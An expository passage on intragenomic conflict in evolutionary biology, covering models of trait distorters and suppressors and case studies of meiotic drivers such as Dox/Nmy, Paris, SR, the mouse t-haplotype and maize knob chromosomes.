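The second case is genomic imprinting, in which a gene is active only when it comes from one particular parent. Suppose an animal's companions share all the genes it inherited from its mother and none of those from its father. If the animal helps a companion, it has one fewer offspring and the companion has 1.5 more. A gene that is active only when it comes from the mother always helps a companion that carries the same gene, so it gains 1.5 copies for each one it loses. A gene that is active whichever parent it came from helps a carrier only half of the time, so it gains 0.75 copies for each one it loses. Selection on the imprinted gene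 therefore favours helping, while selection on ordinary genes, which make up most of the genome, opposes it.

In the third case, a bacterial plasmid carries a gene for a substance that cells release and their neighbours can use. Making the substance slows the producing cell's growth. Because plasmids move between cells, the neighbours are likely to carry the same plasmid even if their chromosomes are unrelated. The plasmid gene can therefore gain from the neighbours' growth, while genes on the producer's chromosome bear the loss.

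With c_sup at 0.05, all three models gave the same pattern as the general one. Weak distorters persisted with little effect, and suppressors removed the strong ones. Substantial distortion again required both a costly suppressor and a high target. The three cases differ greatly in biology, so the pattern does not depend on the distorter working by meiotic drive. However, all three models assume that one suppressor can silence the distorter completely, at a cost that stays the same however strong the distorter is.

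### The time before a suppressor appears

So far the models assume that a suitable suppressor will soon arise by mutation. To drop this assumption, Scott and West modelled a genome in which new distorters keep appearing, each requiring its own suppressor. The model uses these quantities:

- k is the distortion caused by each new distorter.
- γ is the number of loci in the genome.
- θ is the fraction of those loci in the cabal, so 1 − θ is the fraction in the commonwealth.
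- ρ_D is the chance per generation that a given cabal locus produces a new distorter.
- ρ_S is the chance per generation that a given commonwealth locus produces a suppressor of the current distorter.

A new distorter appears every 1/(θγρ_D) generations, and its suppressor follows after a lag of 1/((1 − θ)γρ_S) generations. If alleles spread quickly compared with these waiting times, the trait is distorted by k during the lag and normal for the rest of the cycle. The long-run average distortion is k multiplied by the lag and divided by the length of the cycle:

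average distortion = kθρ_D / ((1 − θ)ρ_S)

The number of loci and the overall mutation rate cancel out because increasing either one raises the rates at which distorters and suppressors arise by the same factor. The formula applies only to distorters strong enough that selection favors suppressing them.

The next table uses values from one of Scott and West's examples, which assumes a million loci and a chance of one in 100 billion per locus per generation for both distorters and suppressors. These values are illustrative, not measured.

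| Cabal's share of the genome, θ | Generations between new distorters | Generations before the suppressor appears | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1% of k |
| 0.036 | 2.8 million | 104,000 | 3.7% of k |
| 0.04 | 2.5 million | 104,000 | 4.2% of k |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 111,000 | 11% of k |
| 0.4 | 250,000 | 167,000 | 67% of k |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100% of k |

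A cabal with 4 per cent of the genome and a distorter of strength 0.6 produces an average distortion of 0.04/0.96 × 0.6 = 0.025. If the cabal had half of the genome, the average would be 0.6, because each new distorter would appear just as the suppressor of the previous one did.

The lag hardly changes between the first row and the fourth. A small cabal loses mainly because it seldom produces a distorter, and the commonwealth's great size barely speeds up its response. During the lag the whole population has the distorted trait, however small the cabal. An average of 4.2 per cent means the trait is fully distorted about one twenty-fourth of the time, or that about one in 24 comparable populations would have the distorted trait at any given moment.

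The formula is also sensitive to the ratio of ρ_D to ρ_S. If suppressors were ten times harder to produce than distorters, a cabal with 4 per cent of the genome would cause an average distortion of 42 per cent of k. If they were 24 times harder to produce, the trait would be distorted permanently. Equal rates are the natural starting point, but as Veller points out, only some loci can produce a suppressor of a given driver. Presumably only some loci can produce distorters too, and no one knows how the two restrictions compare across real conflicts.

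### Large cabals

As the cabal approaches half of the genome, distorters appear so often that several circulate at once, and the simple formula no longer holds. In Scott and West's simulations of this case, with 2,000 individuals, the result depended on how the distorters interacted.

In one version, any active suppressor partly silenced all the distorters, and distorters still did a lot of harm when they were not controlling the trait. Distorters interfered with one another when several were present, so distortion was lower than the formula predicts and fell as genome size increased. In the other version, each distorter was suppressed only by its own dedicated suppressor and did less harm when another distorter controlled the trait. Distortion was then higher than the formula predicts and rose with genome size.

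Scott and West assumed that more refined distorters arise half as often because they require more complex changes. When they also let the strength of each distorter evolve, the average moved back towards the formula, since strong distorters disappeared before many could build up. Genome size, mutation rate and the type of distorter had little effect when the cabal was small. All three real cabals they estimated are below 5 per cent, so the small-cabal results apply to those conflicts.

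### What "majority" means in a genome

In a passage that Veller quotes, Leigh later described a parliament of genes "the overwhelming majority of which will combine against any member" that pursues its own advantage. Genes do not combine in the models. As in Veller's model, each suppressor spreads or fails on its own, and the other loci in the commonwealth matter only as further places where a suppressor could have arisen.

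The condition c_sup < c_trait therefore does not depend on the size of the majority, which also could not help Veller's costly suppressors. The cabal's share of the genome affects only how often distorters appear and how long suppressors take to follow. If the two mutation rates are equal, a commonwealth with 60 per cent of the genome leaves the trait distorted two thirds of the time in the model, whereas a 60 per cent majority in an elected parliament wins every vote.

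Part of the conclusion is also true by definition. Scott and West define the individual's interest as the majority interest within the genome, which is why θ cannot exceed one half. If more than half of the genes gained from a change in a trait, that change would be in the individual's interest, and the remaining genes would become the cabal. No evidence could therefore show a conflict between the majority's interest and the individual's. The substantive claim is that the trait stays close to the value that most genes favour. This would be false if suppression substantially reduced fitness or if suppressors were much rarer than distorters.

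It can also be unclear which genes are in the majority. Gardner and Úbeda (2017) define conflict within a genome as its genes having different agendas, and by a gene they mean a physical piece of DNA or RNA rather than an allele or a locus. On that definition, the copies an animal inherits from its mother and father at the same locus are two different genes. The maternal and paternal copies could favour opposite changes in behaviour towards relatives on one side of the family, and each set makes up about half of the genome. The imprinting model avoids a tie because most genes act the same way whichever parent they came from, and selection on those genes averages over the two origins.

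### What the models leave out

Scott and West do not count ordinary meiotic drivers, including Segregation Distorter (SD), as trait distorters. SD gains by disabling rival sperm and does not need to change any trait of the fly. Scott and West argue that SD itself would benefit from losing its harmful effects on the fly, so selection across the whole genome, including the driver, favours reducing them. Selection on a trait distorter does not favour this, because the distorter gains from the harmful change in the trait.

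The exclusion is consistent with Scott and West's aim of explaining why traits such as sex ratios look well adapted. It also means that *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* covers less than its title might suggest. A driver that lowers every carrier's fertility makes the organism worse at reproducing even if its sex ratio and behaviour are exactly what most genes favour. Scott and West's results do not show that suppressors will remove such a driver. Veller's model is the better guide to that question, and in it the harm suppressors do to fitness is a much greater obstacle. SD may also be a less clear-cut case than the argument implies, because it cannot avoid the loss of sperm without giving up its advantage.

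Some biologists doubt that drivers usually end up suppressed. *Ancient gene drives* describes systems that seem to have stayed at stable frequencies in natural populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years, without taking over or being eliminated. These cases are evidence against the general idea that genomes reliably rid themselves of selfish elements. They are less direct evidence against Scott and West, unless the drivers gain by distorting a trait.

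Another dispute is over whether organisms have a special claim to having interests. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, point to a growing recognition that genes and cells, as well as organisms, can be thought to have agendas. Ågren and Patten later edited a collection of essays, with an opening chapter by Scott and West and one by Patten titled "Internal Conflicts That Organisms Can Live With". Publishers Weekly's review of the collection, *The Paradox of the Organism*, mentions a contributor, an evolutionary biologist, who argues that conflict between levels of an organism is only a metaphor. That objection applies more to the language of cabals and parliaments than to the models, whose results depend on transmission rates and numbers of offspring.

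In their 2019 paper, Scott and West accept that substantial distortion sometimes evolves and that the biological details can matter. They claim only that little distortion is the most common outcome. This weaker claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because any single distorter that persists can count as an exception.

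## Suppressors found in nature and drivers that lack them

Testing the claim that little distortion is the most common outcome requires counting cases. Suppressed drivers are the hardest to count because most of them can be detected only in crosses that remove the suppressor.

### How crosses expose a hidden driver

Suppose the X chromosomes in one fly population carry a driver that disables Y-bearing sperm, and every fly has two copies of an unlinked suppressor. A second population has neither. If a female from the first population mates with a male from the second, their sons inherit the driving X and one copy of the suppressor. One copy is often enough for these sons to father equal numbers of each sex. If the hybrid daughters mate with males from the second population, half of their sons inherit the driving X and, independently, half inherit no suppressor. A quarter of the sons therefore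 have an unsuppressed driver and father mostly daughters.

A slower method, introgression, also locates the suppressor. Breeders cross hybrids back to one species for many generations while selecting for a marked piece of the other species' chromosome. The resulting flies have the first species' genome except for that piece. If the piece has replaced the suppressor, males with two copies father mostly daughters.

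One driver appeared without any backcrossing. *Drosophila pseudoobscura* is a woodland fly of western North America, with an isolated subspecies near Bogotá in Colombia. Sons of Bogotá mothers and North American fathers are nearly sterile, but *Ancient gene drives* reports that they produce a little working sperm as they age and then father mostly daughters. According to *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, both the sterility and the skewed broods map to *Overdrive*, a single locus on the Bogotá X chromosome. The Bogotá subspecies suppresses this driver completely, but the single set of Bogotá autosomes that the hybrids inherit is not enough to do so.

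### *Dox* and the suppressor copied from it

The clearest case of a driver and its suppressor comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. In lines bred from a cross with a related species, *D. sechellia*, some males fathered far more daughters than sons. Geneticists call this the Winters system, after the Californian town where they collected the *D. simulans* flies.

Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, traced the skewed broods to a recessive allele on the third chromosome. They reasoned that it had to be a broken suppressor, because a gene on an autosome gains nothing by skewing the sex ratio. To find it, they replaced parts of the third chromosome with DNA from a third species, *D. mauritiana*, and compared where the crossovers fell in flies with skewed broods and in flies with normal ones. They screened more than 3,000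 recombinants and narrowed the position to 7,000 DNA letters. Two of the last recombinants, one with a working suppressor and one without, differed only by two deletions.

They named the gene *not much yang*, written *Nmy* for the working version and *nmy* for the broken one. The working version contains a sequence of about 345 letters and, a little further on, the same sequence in reverse. The broken version has lost one of these two copies.

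The broken version was already present in the *D. simulans* strain used for the cross, at a frequency of 6.1 per cent. Earlier researchers had thought it came from *D. sechellia*. If the *D. simulans* flies mated at random, only about one male in 270 would have had two broken copies, so the skewed broods would have been easy to miss. Inbreeding the hybrid lines made such males common.

In a companion paper, *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007) looked for the driver that *Nmy* suppresses. By chance they had found an X chromosome that did not skew the broods of *nmy* males. They bred recombinants between it and a driving X and found that the relevant region of the two chromosomes differed only by a deletion of 105 base pairs, which identified the driver as *Distorter on the X*, or *Dox*.

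The bias depends on temperature. Males with *Dox* and no working suppressor fathered 93 per cent daughters when raised at 18 °C and about 60 per cent at 25 °C. They also produced less than half as many working sperm as ordinary males at 18 °C, but about as many at 25 °C. Raising the females or the offspring at a different temperature made no difference, which shows that the damage occurs in the testis.

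A second locus on the X strengthens the drive but does not skew the sex ratio by itself. X chromosomes with both *Dox* and this enhancer produced about 80 per cent daughters at room temperature, compared with 66 per cent for those with *Dox* alone. The enhancer's location on the X fits the theory, since every gene on the X gains from extra daughters.

The two reversed sequences in RNA copied from *Nmy* pair with each other, folding the RNA into a hairpin. In a process called RNA interference, cells cut such double-stranded RNA into short pieces, which guide enzymes to destroy any messenger RNA with a matching sequence. In 2007 the evidence that *Nmy* works this way was the gene's structure and its similarity to *Dox*. Later work, which *Small RNA-mediated suppression of sex chromosome meiotic conflicts during Drosophila male gametogenesis* reviews, found that *Nmy* produces such pieces, mostly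 21 letters long, and that they silence *Dox*.

*Nmy* matches *Dox* because it is a copy of *Dox*. It lacks the three introns of *Dox*, the segments that cells remove when they process RNA, and short duplicated sequences flank the inserted DNA. Both are signs that a cell copied *Dox* RNA back into DNA and inserted it into a gene on the third chromosome. One of the two reversed sequences probably arose later, when part of the copy was duplicated.

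A suppressor made from a copy of the driver can, in principle, work wherever it lands in the genome, so there are more ways for a suppressor to arise than if only mutations in a few particular genes could stop the driver.

Tao and his co-authors also examined males in which the driver, the suppressor or both were missing.

| Driver | Suppressor | Daughters at 16 °C |
|---|---|---|
| *Dox* works | Broken | 97% |
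| *Dox* broken | Broken | 54% |
| *Dox* broken | Works | 54% |

Males with neither gene also had normal sperm development. About 5.7 per cent of their sperm heads looked abnormal under the electron microscope, compared with 5.8 per cent in ordinary males. *Dox* therefore appears to do nothing useful for the fly, and *Nmy* is not needed when *Dox* is absent.

In the third row, none of the 1,058 sperm examined from males with a working *Nmy* and nothing to suppress had abnormal heads. This supports Scott and West's assumption that silencing a gene through RNA does little harm to the carrier, but it rules out only large effects. A suppressor that reduced fertility by a fraction of one per cent would pass this test, and a reduction that small can be enough to stop an unlinked suppressor of a weak driver from spreading.

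Presgraves and colleagues suggest that suppressing a driver could have a less visible drawback. The same RNA machinery also silences transposable elements, so if its capacity is limited, silencing a driver could leave those elements more active. In *D. melanogaster*, RNA against the X-linked driver *Stellate* makes up most of one class of small silencing RNAs, and a gene that regulates this pathway has changed only in that species. Presgraves and colleagues think this change may be an adaptation to the extra load, though it does not show that the load harmed the flies.

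### Repeated rounds in one species

*Dox* is a copy of another X-linked gene, which Tao and his co-authors named *Mother of Dox*. They estimated that *Dox* arose before *D. simulans*, *D. mauritiana* and *D. sechellia* separated, about 200,000 to 400,000 years ago. Copying has continued since. Presgraves and colleagues report five *Dox*-like genes in *D. simulans* and twelve in each of the other two species, all within a million-letter stretch of the X. They found none in more distant relatives. Each of the three species also has two autosomal genes that make hairpin RNAs, and the small RNAs from each gene match a different subset of the *Dox*-like genes.

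A driver probably spreads until a suppressor silences it, and a new or altered copy then escapes the suppressor and starts the cycle again. The gene counts support this history but do not establish it, because few of the copies have been shown to drive. *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* provides functional evidence that the silencing matters. *D. simulans* males that cannot carry out RNA interference are sterile, whereas males of *D. melanogaster*, which has no *Dox* genes, stay fertile without it. *Regulatory logic of endogenous RNAi in silencing de novo genomic conflicts* describes a second family of X-linked genes that multiplied in *D. simulans* and now has its own hairpin RNAs.

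Geneticists discovered another system, Durham, when they replaced part of the third chromosome of *D. simulans* with the matching part from *D. mauritiana*, which removed a suppressor called *too much yin*, or *Tmy*. Of about 20 loci on that chromosome that make hybrid males sterile, *tmy* had the strongest effect. Tao and his co-authors counted Durham as independent of Winters because *Tmy* does not suppress *Dox*. Presgraves and colleagues now place *Tmy* in the same family of drivers and suppressors, so the two systems may be parts of the same conflict.

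The third system, Paris, is unrelated to *Dox*. It includes a duplication of 37,500 DNA letters that spans six genes. Fouvry, Ogereau and colleagues (2011) sequenced this duplication in *Sequence Analysis of the Segmental Duplication Responsible for Paris Sex-Ratio Drive*. In males with a Paris X, 92 to 96 per cent of Y chromosomes fail to separate properly in the second division of meiosis, and most sperm that should have carried a Y never mature. Some sperm that have lost the Y still fertilise eggs, which is why 15 to 30 per cent of the few sons are sterile.

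Paris is the one case in which biologists have watched a driver and its suppressors spread in the wild. *Ancient gene drives* describes how the driver moved out of south-east Africa to the islands of the Indian Ocean and north to Egypt over about two decades. Populations became strongly female-biased when it arrived. Suppressors on the autosomes and the Y followed within years, and sex ratios returned to normal. This agrees with Scott and West's prediction that suppressors with a large advantage spread quickly. The short delay probably also means that the suppressors migrated from elsewhere, since new mutations would take much longer to arise and spread in each place.

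A suppressor of one driver does not necessarily work on another. *An X-Linked Sex Ratio Distorter in Drosophila simulans* reports tests on another line of *D. simulans* with skewed broods. Males from this line were crossed to females from a strain with two copies of both suppressors, *Nmy* and *Tmy*. The sons would have had normal broods if either suppressor worked on the driver, but 80.5 per cent of their 4,208 offspring were female. The driver is therefore probably new, although it could be a variant of a known driver that has escaped suppression.

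A skewed brood from a hybrid also does not prove that a driver had been suppressed. When Tao and his co-authors put the Y chromosome of *D. sechellia* into *D. simulans* males with a Paris X, only 33 per cent of the offspring were daughters. They attributed the excess of sons to a new incompatibility between two chromosomes that had evolved separately.

### Suppressors of Segregation Distorter

Segregation Distorter (SD) lies on an autosome, so it leaves the sex ratio unchanged. Chang and colleagues surveyed 90 inbred strains for suppressors by crossing each strain, in both directions, to flies with SD-Mad, the strong variant from Wisconsin. A male gets his X from his mother, so sons of a surveyed mother had that strain's X, while sons of an SD-Mad mother had an X known to carry no suppressors. The autosomes were the same in both groups. A lower SD transmission rate in the first group points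 to a suppressor on the X, though the two groups also differ in the Y.

Without suppressors, every offspring inherited SD-Mad. In the crosses, transmission varied significantly between strains but very little within them, as expected if inherited differences were responsible. Chang and colleagues concluded that suppressors are frequent, mostly unlinked to SD, and keep SD rare even though most of the strains have large *Responder* blocks.

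Measurements of how much these suppressors reduce fitness are hard to find. Theory suggests that the reduction must be small if the only benefit of suppression is the one Veller modelled. Suppose SD makes up 3 per cent of second chromosomes, kills flies with two copies, and has δ = 0.5 averaged over the sexes. Veller's formula then gives an unlinked suppressor an advantage of about 0.0009, so a suppressor that reduced fertility by more than 0.1 per cent would become rarer. Suppressors that are common in a population with little SD are therefore nearly harmless, left over from a time when SD was more common, or useful in another way, for example by saving sperm that compete with those of other males.

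Some suppressors gain a transmission advantage of their own. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) describes one in fission yeast. The driver *wtf13* makes a poison that kills spores lacking its antidote. A related gene, *wtf18-2*, which arose spontaneously in a laboratory strain, makes an antidote but no poison. This antidote protects only the spores that inherit *wtf18-2*.

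Suppose a parent has one copy of each gene, the genes separate independently, and the poison and both antidotes always work. A quarter of the spores inherit neither gene and die. Of the survivors, two thirds carry *wtf13* and two thirds carry *wtf18-2*. Without the suppressor, all the survivors would carry *wtf13*. The suppressor therefore reduces the driver's bias, but each gene is in more than the half of survivors that Mendel's law predicts.

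### An old driver that nothing suppresses

A second driver in *D. pseudoobscura*, found in North America and called *Sex-Ratio* (SR), is the best-studied example of one that appears to lack suppressors. Males with an SR chromosome pass it to all of their offspring and father no fertile sons. SR makes up as much as 30 per cent of X chromosomes near the border between the United States and Mexico. It becomes rarer northwards, until it is absent in Canada, and southwards towards Guatemala. This pattern has stayed the same for at least 80 years. The driver lies in a set of inversions more than a million years old, which cause over 2,100 genes to be inherited together.

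Researchers looked for suppressors in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s and found none. *Ancient gene drives* goes through the possible reasons:

- Biologists may have missed the suppressors. This is unlikely after so many searches, most of them in populations where SR is common.
- SR may do too little harm to select for suppression. But it removes all sons from a male's brood, and females with two copies have fewer than half as many offspring as other females.
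- The species may be unable to suppress drivers. Its Bogotá subspecies suppresses *Overdrive* completely, so this is not a general inability.
- The right mutation may not have occurred. The species numbers in the hundreds of thousands and has had about a million years, which makes bad luck less plausible.
- SR may have become too complex to suppress.

The last explanation depends on the inversions. After a suppressor spreads, a mutation inside the inverted region might allow the driver to work again. Because the mutation is linked to the driver, it shares the driver's gain and spreads with it. The suppressor then has no effect, and it disappears if it reduces fitness at all. The next suppressor has to overcome both the original driver and the added component. After several rounds, a single mutation might no longer be enough to suppress the driver. *Ancient gene drives* offered this as speculation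 in 2019 and pointed out that once the old suppressors have gone, components that served only to evade them should decay or disappear if they reduce fitness.

Evidence for such a history has since appeared. In *Extensive Recombination Suppression and Epistatic Selection Causes Chromosome-Wide Differentiation*, Fuller, Koury and colleagues (2020) found that recombination is suppressed along much of the SR chromosome and that selection favours particular combinations of its genes. In the preprint *Drive, suppression, and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the history of SR and conclude that drive, suppression and escape from suppression shaped its genetic structure. They think its current lack of suppressors is temporary.

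The evidence that SR was suppressed in the past is stronger than the forecast that it will be suppressed again. If SR escaped earlier suppressors, then the genome did respond to it, and the present lack of an effective suppressor is one stage in a conflict. Whether another suppressor will evolve depends on how hard SR has become to suppress, which neither a reconstruction of the past nor eighty years of observation settles. In Scott and West's example, a suppressor takes about 100,000 generations to appear, while biologists have observed SR for perhaps 500. Over that period, a driver in a long gap between suppressors would look the same as one that nothing can suppress.

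Tunisian *D. subobscura* weakly suppress a driving X that is native to North Africa and not found in Europe. *Strong hybrid male incompatibilities impede the spread of a selfish chromosome* compared males with this X on three genetic backgrounds. Males with part of their genome from Spain or the United Kingdom fathered a larger share of daughters than Tunisian males did. Suppression in Tunisia has not removed the driver, and the driver's distribution has not changed noticeably since the 1960s.

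### Females that mate with several males

SR has not spread to every population, so something other than a suppressor must hold it back. One candidate is polyandry, in which females mate with more than one male. A male with SR loses the half of his sperm that carry a Y. This hardly matters when his mate has no other partner, because enough sperm remain to fertilise her eggs. If she also mates with an ordinary male, the SR male fathers fewer of her offspring because he has fewer sperm.

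Experiments with *D. pseudoobscura* support each step. SR males transfer fewer sperm and do poorly in sperm competition. Females in laboratory populations with SR males evolved to mate with more males. Populations were less likely to die out from SR when females mated with several males. There is no evidence that females recognise and avoid SR males, so the check operates after mating.

In the wild, females mate more often in northern populations, where SR is rare, than in southern ones. *D. neotestacea*, another North American fly with a driving X, shows the same association. Something else that changes with latitude could affect both mating frequency and the driver's frequency, so the association does not by itself establish cause. Biologists do not know why polyandry varies, but the difference is partly genetic, and raising flies at different temperatures in the laboratory did not change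 how often females mated.

A short calculation shows why polyandry alone cannot explain the stable pattern. Let p be the frequency of SR in eggs, which is also its frequency among males, since a male's only X comes from his mother. Let a be the number of offspring an SR male fathers compared with an ordinary male, and let h be the fraction of offspring that females with two copies lose. All of an SR male's sperm carry SR, while only half of an ordinary male's sperm carry an X. The share of SR among X-bearing sperm is therefore

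q = 2ap / (2ap + 1 − p)

A fraction pq of the females then have two copies. If females with one copy lose nothing, the frequency of SR in eggs stops changing at

p = (2a − 1) / (4ah)

The next table uses h = 0.55, which matches the finding that females with two copies have fewer than half as many offspring as others.

| Offspring fathered by an SR male, compared with an ordinary male | Frequency at which SR settles |
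|---|---|
| Equal | 45% |
| 0.8 | 34% |
| 0.7 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 or less | SR disappears |

If h is zero, there is no such resting point, and SR spreads to the whole population when a is above one half and disappears when a is below one half. Polyandry can therefore determine whether SR spreads, but the harm to females with two copies keeps it at an intermediate frequency. This agrees with the published models that *Ancient gene drives* cites, in which polyandry alone did not produce a stable mixture. The two factors together can produce a gradient like the one in North America.

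By the same calculation, an SR male's loss of half his sperm is not enough to explain why SR is absent from Canada. Suppose an SR male has half as many sperm as each of his ordinary rivals, and males father offspring in proportion to their sperm. With one rival, he fathers a third of the brood instead of the half an ordinary male would father, so a is two thirds. With two rivals, a is 0.6. However many rivals there are, a stays above one half, so SR would still spread. In the north, SR males must therefore father fewer offspring than expected from their sperm numbers, or SR must have some other disadvantage there.

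Polyandry works against any driver that destroys or disables a male's sperm, because such a driver weakens him in sperm competition. The earlier experiment in which competition between males reversed the spread of a driving X is consistent with this. Unlike a suppressor, polyandry leaves the bias intact, so an SR male in a northern forest still fathers only daughters, but fewer of them.

### Why wild mice carry so few t-haplotypes

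The mouse t-haplotype also seems to lack suppressors, although it is about three million years old. Presgraves and colleagues know of none, apart from a possible exception in a 1986 paper by Gummere and colleagues. They report that between 0 and about 30 per cent of mice in a wild population carry a t-haplotype. If two copies are lethal and males pass the haplotype to 90 per cent of their offspring, the model predicts that 67 per cent of mice will carry it.

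Sperm competition can account for much of the gap, because about half of a carrier's sperm swim badly. In the 2011 paper that introduced the predicted frequencies, Manser and colleagues linked a decline of the haplotype in a wild population to females mating with several males.

The earlier model shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose a carrier male fathers only a fraction a of the offspring that an ordinary male does, with everything else unchanged, including 90 per cent transmission. Carriers then make up 50 per cent of adults at a = 0.8, 35 per cent at 0.7 and 13 per cent at 0.6, compared with 67 per cent when a = 1. The haplotype cannot spread if a is below about 0.56. To match wild frequencies, carrier males would therefore have to father roughly a third fewer offspring than other males.

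Polyandry could produce a loss of nearly that size. Suppose six of a male's ten mates each also mate with one ordinary male. An ordinary male would father all of the young in the other four litters and half of those in the six shared ones, equal to seven full litters. A carrier that fathered only 15 per cent of each shared litter would have a total of 4.9, or 30 per cent less. If he fathered a third of each shared litter, as the loss of half his sperm would imply, his total would be six litters, or 14 per cent less, and most populations would have far more carriers than biologists find. Polyandry is therefore enough to explain the scarcity of carriers only if they do much worse in shared litters than their number of good sperm implies, or if nearly all litters have several fathers.

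Other factors probably contribute. Mice often live in small breeding groups, where a haplotype that kills embryos with two copies can vanish by chance. Transmission may also be below 90 per cent in some matings, as the crosses between two carriers suggested. Selection for a suppressor is weak when the driver is rare, so whatever keeps the t-haplotype rare may also have slowed the evolution of suppressors against it.

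### How often suppression is found

No review gives a reliable figure for the percentage of drivers that are suppressed. *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* describes three patterns among drivers that skew the sex ratio. Some have suppressors on both the autosomes and the Y, some have none on the autosomes, and some have none at all. The table lists the fly and mouse drivers for which there is reasonable evidence that suppressors are present or absent.

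| Driver | Species | Driver's chromosome | Suppression | Where the suppressors lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winters (*Dox*) | *D. simulans* | X | Yes | Third chromosome |
| Durham | *D. simulans* | X | Yes | Third chromosome |
| Paris | *D. simulans* | X | Yes | Autosomes and Y |
| *Overdrive* | *D. pseudoobscura*, Bogotá | X | Complete | Not shown by the hybrid cross |
| *Stellate* | *D. melanogaster* | X | Yes | Y |
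| North African driver | *D. subobscura* | X | Weak | Not shown by the crosses |
| SD | *D. melanogaster* | Second | Common | Mostly unlinked |
| SR | *D. pseudoobscura*, North America | X | None found | |
| t-haplotype | House mouse | 17 | None confirmed | |

Seven of the nine have some suppression, and at least four of those seven have unlinked suppressors. The Y-linked suppressors do not count as unlinked in Veller's sense, because a male's X and Y go into different sperm, which puts the Y in the position of an allele directly opposite the driver. The Y loses the most from the drive, so it gains the most from stopping it.

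This sample is small and far from random. Most of it comes from fruit flies, which geneticists have crossed more than almost any other animal, and most of the drivers are on the X. Presgraves and colleagues report more than 20 independent sex-linked drivers in *Drosophila* but only one on an autosome, even though most fly genes are on autosomes. Part of the imbalance arises because sex-linked drivers skew the sex ratio, which is easy to see.

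The ratio also has a biological cause, which is that the X and Y do not recombine. As *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation* explains, any gene on the X can therefore attack any target on the Y without the risk that a crossover will put both on one chromosome, which would then destroy itself. The 20 to 1 ratio thus reflects both how drivers arise and how biologists find them, and no one knows how much each contributes.

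A count of suppressed drivers is biased in both directions, because it misses fully suppressed drivers and drivers that have spread to every member of a population. It also misses weak drivers, against which unlinked suppressors have the least advantage in Veller's model.

Drivers that skew the sex ratio are also unusually easy to suppress, because restoring the ratio immediately benefits a suppressor's carriers, as in Scott and West's models. The high rate of suppression among known drivers thus supports Leigh's claim best for strong drivers that distort the sex ratio. It gives much less support for weak drivers on the autosomes, where the theory gives the most reason to doubt the claim.

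Genome sequences offer a way to find drivers that crosses miss. In 1992 the biologist Laurence Hurst predicted from its genetics that *Stellate* was a relict driver. It exists in many copies on the X, a related set of genes on the Y silences it, and males that lack both sets are fertile. Experiments have since confirmed that *Stellate* skews the sex ratio. Presgraves and colleagues propose searching genomes for genes with the same combination of features, such as activity in the testis, presence in only a few related species, and matching small RNAs. Such a search would still favour drivers that already have RNA suppressors, but it would not depend on a visible effect in the offspring.

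## Egg-biased drive and the features of meiosis that make cheating hard

Only one cell from each female meiosis becomes the egg, so a driver can gain without destroying anything by getting into that cell more than half the time. *Testing a candidate meiotic drive locus identified by pool sequencing* (2023) reserves the phrase "true" meiotic drive for this process and lists examples from maize, monkeyflowers, fruit flies and mice.

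A driver can increase its chance of entering the egg only at a division that separates it from the other allele, and crossing-over determines which division that is. Suppose a female has a driver, D, and an ordinary allele, d. If no crossover falls between the locus and the centromere, both copies of D stay on one chromosome and both copies of d on the other, so D and d separate at the first division. A single crossover there leaves each chromosome with one copy of D and one of d, so they separate at the second division.

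Let F be the share of meioses in which the alleles separate at the second division. A driver that acts at the first division and never fails reaches the egg whenever the alleles separate at that division and half the time otherwise, so it ends up in 1 − F/2 of the eggs. A driver that acts at the second division and never fails ends up in (1 + F)/2 of them.

| Crossovers between the locus and its centromere | F | Eggs with a first-division driver | Eggs with a second-division driver |
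|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Always two | 1/2 | 75% | 75% |
| A varying number, far from the centromere | About 2/3 | 67% | 83% |
| Always one | 1 | 50% | 100% |

### Maize chromosomes with knobs

Abnormal chromosome 10 in maize drives at the second division of meiosis. It carries several huge blocks of repeated DNA called knobs. *Mechanisms, Machinery, and Dynamics of Chromosome Segregation in Zea mays* describes these as made of two main repeats, knob180 and TR-1. Presgraves and colleagues report that the chromosome also encodes two kinesins. Kinesins are motor proteins that travel along the fibres of the spindle, the structure that pulls chromosomes apart. Each of the two kinesins interacts with one of the two repeats.

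In maize, chromosome knobs move towards the ends of the spindle faster than the centromeres do, and the four products of female meiosis lie in a row. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* describes how a crossover between the centromere and a knob leaves each of the two cells from the first division with one chromatid that has the knob and one that doesn't. At the second division the knobs reach the outer ends first, so they end up in the top and bottom cells of the row. Only the bottom cell goes on to produce the egg.

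The highest reported transmission is 83 per cent, the table's figure for a driver that never fails and lies far from its centromere. This suggests that, in the best case, the knobs almost always reach the outer cells once a crossover occurs, and that the number of suitable crossovers limits transmission. Haig notes that abnormal chromosome 10 increases crossing-over between itself and the centromere, which should strengthen its drive.

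Knobs on other maize chromosomes also drive when abnormal chromosome 10 is present, so an allele next to one of those knobs gains from abnormal chromosome 10 despite being unlinked to it. The argument that a driver harms unlinked genes without benefiting them therefore fails for these genes, and Leigh's cabal can include parts of several chromosomes.

The chromosome is still uncommon, found in only about 6 per cent of maize lines. Plants with two copies make fewer seeds and less viable pollen.

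### Centromeres that compete for the egg

The centromere is the obvious candidate for drive at the first division. No crossover can separate a centromere from itself, so F is always 0, and a centromere that biased the division perfectly would reach every egg. *Genetic and environmental influences on the distributions of three chromosomal drive haplotypes* mentions mouse strains in which larger centromeres go to the egg more often. A centromere in the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus* is another well-studied case.

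A centromere can favour the egg's side only if the two ends of the spindle differ. According to Haig, the first spindle in a mouse egg cell forms in the middle and then moves to the surface, led by whichever end is nearer. The cell then pinches off the outer set of chromosomes as the first polar body. A driving centromere must either influence which way the spindle moves or turn round afterwards. Which of these is possible depends on whether the centromeres take up their positions before or after the spindle's direction is settled.

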